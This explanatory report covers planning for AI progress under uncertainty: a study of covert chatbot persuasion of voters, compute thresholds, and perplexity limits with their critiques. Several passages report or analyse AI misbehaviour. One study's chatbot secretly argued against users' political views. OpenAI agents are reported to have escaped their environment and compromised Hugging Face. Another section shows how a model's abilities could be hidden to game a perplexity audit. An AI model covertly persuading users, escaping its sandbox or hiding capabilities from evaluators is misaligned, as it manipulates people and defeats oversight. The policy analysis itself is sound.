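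Researchers built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly assigned the participants to three groups. For the next eight weeks, the first group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group did too, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

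| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the hidden arguments, partly because few of the chatbot's conversations included those arguments. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of them. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not seen it mention basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Even after that change, 40% of the group never saw the chatbot mention it.

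The rarity of the hidden arguments explains only a factor of two in this gap, however. Velez and colleagues estimate that the arguments changed the attitudes of people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. People who received more of the arguments were no more persuaded. The hidden arguments had a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The researchers also measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, before it could fade. In a separate test on attitudes to social media, about 60% of the initial effect remained after three weeks. If the same share remained here, the open conversation would still have several times the effect of the hidden arguments.

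A company could instruct its chatbot to argue more often or more forcefully, but users might notice. Even in this restrained version, people in the hidden-persuasion group were more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to recommend it. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company's chatbot might be more persuasive if the company trained the model to persuade, or if users had trusted the company for years.

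The effect could also grow without any change in the models. In late September 2026, only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a recommendation on how to vote. If many more people asked chatbots for political advice, the results of the open conversation would become a better guide to the effect than those of the hidden one.

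## How can people plan when the rate is unknown?

A government preparing for a powerful new kind of AI has to choose a date by which to be ready. The median forecast is the date that the AI is as likely to arrive before as after. It is the best choice only if being ready a year late does as much harm as being ready a year early.

Suppose that each year of being ready too soon costs *E*, in wasted money or needless rules, and each year of being ready too late costs *L*. The average cost is lowest if the government picks the date at which:

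**chance that the AI has already arrived = E ÷ (E + L)**

If being late is as bad as being early, a planner should aim to be ready by the median date, when there is a 50% chance that the AI has already arrived. If being late is nine times as bad, the planner should aim for the date when that chance is 10%. In August 2026, Eli Lifland forecast a median date of January 2030 for an AI that could replace a company's programmers, with a 10% chance that it would arrive before June 2027. A planner who accepted that forecast and thought being late was nine times as bad should therefore aim to be ready more than two and a half years before the median.

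The formula requires a probability for every date, and forecasters disagree about these probabilities. Even a single group can revise its own within three months, as Lifland and colleagues did after METR's report. Deep uncertainty is the term for situations where people cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities. Researchers have developed several ways to choose a policy in these situations without settling the forecast first.

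### Minimax regret and robust choice

A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best policy for the future that actually happens. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, a rule now called minimax regret. The table gives invented losses, which combine the cost of preparing with the damage from being unprepared, with regrets in brackets.

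| Policy | Slow progress | Middle | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 12 (0) | 100 (70) | 70 |
| Prepare in stages | 10 (10) | 15 (3) | 50 (20) | 20 |
| Prepare fully now | 30 (30) | 30 (18) | 30 (0) | 30 |

Someone who plans for the middle case would wait, and would lose 100 if progress turned out to be fast. Under minimax regret, the choice is to prepare in stages, because that policy is never worse than the best one by more than 20, although it is not the best in any of the three futures.

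This result depends on the losses. Each loss in the example is the cost of preparing, which is 0, 10 or 30, plus any damage. The next table keeps the preparation costs but changes the damage.

| Damage from being unprepared | Largest regret: wait | Largest regret: stages | Largest regret: fully now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as large | 2 | 10 | 30 | Wait |
| As above | 70 | 20 | 30 | Stages |
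| Twice as large | 170 | 60 | 30 | Fully now |

Two people who agree about the speed of AI progress could still choose opposite policies because they disagree about how harmful being unprepared would be. Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so adding one far-fetched disaster to the list of futures can determine the choice.

In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at the research organisation RAND developed in the early 2000s, analysts test each policy against a very large number of simulated futures, look for one that does acceptably in most of them, and then find out which conditions would make it fail. If the slow and middle cases in the first table are equally likely, preparing in stages has the lowest average loss whenever the chance of fast progress is between about 12% and 47%. Someone who puts that chance at 15% and someone who puts it at 45% can then support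 the same policy without resolving their disagreement.

### Options and triggers

Preparing in stages usually means taking small steps now that make it possible to do more later. A government might hire technical staff, or pass a law giving a regulator powers to use only when needed. If progress is slow, the government has lost little. Some decisions remove options, such as publishing a model's weights, because nobody can then recall all the copies.

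An adaptive plan sets in advance which observations will lead to which actions. Britain's Environment Agency uses this approach for flood defences in its Thames Estuary 2100 plan. The agency does not know how fast the sea will rise, so it tracks sea level and other indicators, and has worked out, for different rates of rise, how early it must decide whether to replace the Thames Barrier.

Agreeing on a trigger early matters because people's incentives change later. A company that has just trained a valuable model has a strong motive to find fault with a measurement that would stop it from using the model. But unlike sea level, AI capabilities rise quickly and are hard to measure. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

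### Acting early or waiting for evidence

Two or three more years of data would show which of the curves fitted to past progress is wrong, but responding also takes time. Suppose a government decides that models with a time horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, would be dangerous without new safeguards. The best models are now at about 40 hours, one-fiftieth of that. If horizons double every seven months, models will reach 2,000 hours in 40 months. If they double every 3.6 months, it will take 20 months. Safeguards that need two years to put in place would be ready 16 months early at the slower rate and four months late at the faster one.

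The table gives lead times for several kinds of response, and how much horizons would grow in the meantime.

| What has to happen | Example | Time taken | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment of a company | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | 3 months | 1.3× | 1.8× |
| Pre-training a large model | A run of three months | 3 months | 1.3× | 1.8× |
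| State law | California's SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 1 year | 3.3× | 10× |
| Large international law | EU AI Act, from proposal to first duties for general-purpose models | 4.3 years | 170× | 22,000× |
| Safety research | Training on human feedback, from a 2017 paper to OpenAI's InstructGPT | 4.6 years | 230× | 40,000× |
| Chip plant | TSMC's first in Arizona, from announcement to volume production | 4.5 years | 210× | 33,000× |

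No trend is likely to continue long enough to produce the largest of these numbers, but the numbers do show that a developer can train several generations of models while a legislature considers one law. Safety research is the hardest to schedule, because nobody knows beforehand whether an idea will work.

Acting early is also risky, because a law may regulate the wrong things. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act contained no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers had to add them when ChatGPT appeared during negotiations.

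The lead times suggest starting the slow work first, especially work that would be useful however fast AI progresses. A company can postpone a training run within days, so it can wait for better evidence before deciding. Designers fix a chip's specification two and a half to four years before the chip reaches data centres, so a feature that lets chips report how people use them needs an earlier decision. Legislators can also help governments respond faster later by letting a regulator change a technical threshold without a new law.

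### How a compute threshold decays

Many rules for AI apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The appeal is that developers know this number before training starts, and that it exempts nearly all small projects. But if software efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, the compute needed for a given capability after *t* years is:

**compute needed = compute needed today ÷ gᵗ**

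For a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, this gives:

| Time from now | Efficiency doubles yearly | Triples yearly | Grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 3 years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| 5 years | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²³ | 10²¹ |

A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would stop covering the capability almost immediately. The table uses rates from the middle and lower end of the published estimates, and after three years the results already differ by a factor of more than 100.

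Compute thresholds are harder to enforce when training needs less compute, because more organisations can afford it. The startup Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. The run used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about half of GPT-3's compute, and cost about $0.5 million. At the same price per operation, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $320 million, 3.7 × 10²⁴ about $12 million and 10²³ about $320,000. Only a few companies can pay $320 million, but thousands of organisations could pay $320,000. Magic's advantage ranged from 15 to 127 times depending on the rival model and the test text, so no single correction to a threshold would suit every developer.

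Training-compute thresholds have already missed important models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports his view that a rule based only on 10²⁶ would miss capable models, and that this had left the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵, the level above which the EU AI Act treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk unless its developer shows otherwise.

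Lowering a threshold tenfold offsets about two years of efficiency gains if efficiency triples each year, and one year if it grows tenfold. It also covers more models that pose little risk. Anthropic expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors', because it thinks it trains more efficiently than they do.

International agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters have the same weakness. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) described a plan that would let developers publish new algorithms, on the reasoning that only monitored clusters would be large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, smaller unmonitored clusters could become dangerous much sooner. Another forum user replied that McCandlish had said "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more.

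### Could a cap on compute last longer?

Unlike a threshold, which determines which models a rule covers, a cap forbids training runs above a certain size. Forethought discusses a proposed treaty that would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty's drafters expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of three each year, so they also wanted to restrict research on algorithms, which they admitted was normally a bad idea.

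That restriction would be less necessary if most improvements are scale-dependent. A method that cuts compute by a factor of 100 at 10²⁶ FLOP might cut it by only a factor of 10 at 10²⁴, so developers below the cap would benefit less. Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles about every seven months when compute grows and every 13 months when it is fixed, which gives a rough idea of the difference. Over three years, a requirement of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to 2.8 × 10²⁴ at the first rate and 1.5 × 10²⁵ at the second. Even the slower rate may be too high for the future, because it includes the one-off switch to Transformers.

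The same reasoning counts against plans that let compute grow while holding back algorithms. *AI 2040*, one such plan, would allow training runs to grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035. If a method gives a twofold gain at 10²⁶ FLOP, researchers could easily overlook it in a noisy comparison with a well-tuned older method. Forethought estimates that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28-fold at 10¹⁷. If the overlooked method's gain grew at the same rate, it would be roughly 200-fold at 10³², and even a careless experiment would reveal it. Forethought adds that larger scales may also make new kinds of improvement possible, which would increase the supply of ideas.

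Recent experience gives less reason for confidence in a cap. McCandlish attributes much of the latest improvement to algorithms rather than more compute, and expects algorithms to improve faster as AI does more of the research. A cap would also give developers more reason to look for improvements that don't require larger training runs. It would probably slow progress, but the evidence does not justify relying on the same cap for many years.

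### Triggers in company policies

Some companies already have policies that depend on the measured rate of progress. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. METR's estimate of 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3, could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

With an error that large, the company has to choose whether to risk acting too early or too late. To be fairly sure of acting before the true figure passes 2, it would have to act when the measured figure reaches about 1.3, which could also occur with no acceleration at all. If it waits until the measured figure reaches 3, it will rarely act too early, but the true figure may have passed 2 many months before.

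The wording also matters. If the threshold counts only AI's contribution, the speed-up of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report is below it. A company can therefore dispute whether it has reached even a precisely written trigger.

Planning is harder when a company collects the evidence about itself and keeps much of it private. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration at an earlier stage of automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on private evidence, including internal test suites and a staff survey. An outsider with only the published version could not have judged whether the company was near its threshold.

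### OpenAI's proposal for perplexity limits

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different kind of trigger in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

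Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*) over all the tokens in a test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50%, but does not know what they will be.

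Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit is not eroded by better pre-training methods. A developer that finds a way to reach 0.70 with a tenth of the compute still reaches 0.70. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a post by a METR employee, speaking personally, who considered perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason.

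How soon such a limit would matter depends on the rate of progress, which nobody knows. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at OpenAI's rate of improvement before February 2026, but less than five months at its rate since then. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, suspects that the recent acceleration may be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text.

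### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan called loss, the same quantity as log-perplexity, an excellent research tool. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which has produced some of the largest recent gains. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's main examples, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

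| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The score rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in perplexity. That is more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The gap is even wider over a longer period, since GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier.

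Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but not an upper bound. A model that crosses a perplexity limit is therefore almost certainly powerful, but a model that has not crossed it could be powerful too. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes Anthropic's concern that companies would respond to such a limit by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and by using the delay to find better training methods.

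Kaplan would instead combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up research. Independent auditors working inside each company would check the results. This covers more of the problem, but the acceleration measure has the wide margin of error already described, and capability scores are easy to raise or lower by changing the tests. Pachocki's proposal also mentioned "other measurements", so the two positions are closer than they appear.

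### Cheating and comparison

A developer under a perplexity limit would want its model to score badly on the test without becoming less useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project show how easy this could be. If a model never outputs the letter Z, it gives every token containing Z a probability of zero, and its perplexity is infinite. Nobody would miss that trick, but subtler ones exist. Suppose a model's true log-perplexity is 0.70, and its developer makes it assign a probability of one in ten billion to a random 1% of the correct tokens. Each of those contributes 23 to the average instead of 0.70, so the result is:

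**0.99 × 0.70 + 0.01 × 23 = 0.92**

A model whose developer had hidden some of its abilities could look slightly worse than GPT-4 on paper. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) recommends that auditors catch this by reading the training code and data, and perhaps by briefly retraining the model to bring out the hidden abilities.

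Even honest developers' figures are hard to compare, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their log-perplexities, or losses per token, are 0.77 and 0.59. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text removes this difference, and Magic already reports its results that way. A neutral body would also need to supply a secret test text that no company had trained on.

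Even with perfect measurements of prediction accuracy, planners wouldn't know how much capability a given improvement adds. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that prediction accuracy need not rise in proportion to capability. If the lowest achievable prediction error were 0.05 below the current best, the remaining advance in capability could be small or very large.

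A more serious problem with any limit on finished models is that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held. Over two years, a ninefold improvement would build up unused if software efficiency tripled each year, or a hundredfold improvement if it grew tenfold each year. Someone could steal the new algorithms, or a company that left the agreement could use them all at once. Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay is still worthwhile unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good. They support perplexity limits as one part of a larger scheme, but prefer rules that also slow the discovery of algorithms. They also think existing pre-trained models may be good enough to turn into a superhuman AI researcher with further post-training.

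Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a rule that needs less measurement. Companies would wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. If a new generation normally takes six months and the wait is two months, the cycle becomes a third longer. Somebody would still have to decide which models advance the frontier and check that no company uses them early.

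### Which information would change decisions?

More information is useful for planning only if it could change the choice. In the first example, someone who puts the chance of fast progress at 30% would prepare in stages, and would still do so if they learned the chance was 20% or 40%. Another benchmark score is unlikely to shift anyone's estimate much more than that. Evidence about the causes of progress could shift it more, for example by showing whether AI or a one-off change in training explains most of the recent acceleration. Evidence on whether progress would continue with a fixed amount of compute would show how long a cap could last.

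Companies hold most of this evidence. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed three things that Anthropic would report and other developers could report too: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The division of compute may be the most useful of these for triggers. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A large shift of compute from serving customers to running experiments would be hard to hide from an auditor, and it would be visible before the resulting models.

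Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. METR's experience suggests that such access is useful but limited. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed, so readers at least knew what was missing. But METR reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Full publication would let more people look for errors, but it might not settle the question.

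Disclosing even a single number can be valuable. Before McCandlish's announcement, outsiders had overestimated the compute behind Claude models, and had therefore underestimated how far a compute threshold had decayed. Competitors also learn from such disclosures, as both Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned when they published their figures. Companies can reduce this problem by giving sensitive data to auditors or a regulator and only the conclusions to the public, but the public then has to take those conclusions on trust.

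Incident reports show what systems did outside a test, and they can prompt faster decisions than a trend does. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face. SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Reports of near misses would be especially useful because they can provide a warning before serious harm occurs. A low number of reports may mean that systems are safe or that nobody is looking for incidents, so regulators need audits to interpret it.

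### The case against preparing heavily

Preparing for fast progress takes money and skilled people away from other uses, and most of that spending is wasted if progress is slow. Governments may also spend the money badly. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, questions whether the US government could distribute billions of dollars of AI wealth to everyone's benefit, as OpenAI has proposed. It accepts that safety nets may need to change, but quotes an argument against adding AI to existing systems and assuming their flaws will disappear.

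Rules written for an imagined future can also be wrong and hard to reverse. A licence designed around very large training runs might burden the few companies that do them while missing a cheaper, more dangerous method. Established companies can afford compliance staff more easily than new ones, and may then defend a bad rule because it keeps competitors out. Frequent false alarms may also lead people to ignore a correct warning. In 2019, for example, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

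Delay also postpones benefits. OpenAI mentions new medicines, stronger infrastructure and solutions to old scientific problems, and expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. A slowdown by a few careful companies could therefore lose some of the benefits without preventing the risks. A simple test is whether:

**reduction in the chance of disaster × cost of disaster > benefits lost by delay**

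Suppose a one-year delay loses benefits worth 1% of a year's economic output but makes a disaster less likely. If the disaster would cost a fifth of a year's output, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the probability of disaster by more than 5 percentage points. If the disaster would cost 20 years' output, a reduction of just over 0.05 points is enough. People whose estimates of the harm differ a hundredfold can therefore disagree about delay even if they accept the same forecast.

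These objections are strongest against expensive measures that are hard to undo, such as a long halt to development or a large permanent programme. They are weaker against incident reporting, better security for model weights, or a small team of government experts, which cost little and would be useful even if progress slowed. For the measures in between, legislators can limit the harm from a mistake by giving a rule an expiry date. Supporters then have to show that the rule still works, and an outdated threshold lapses unless somebody updates it.
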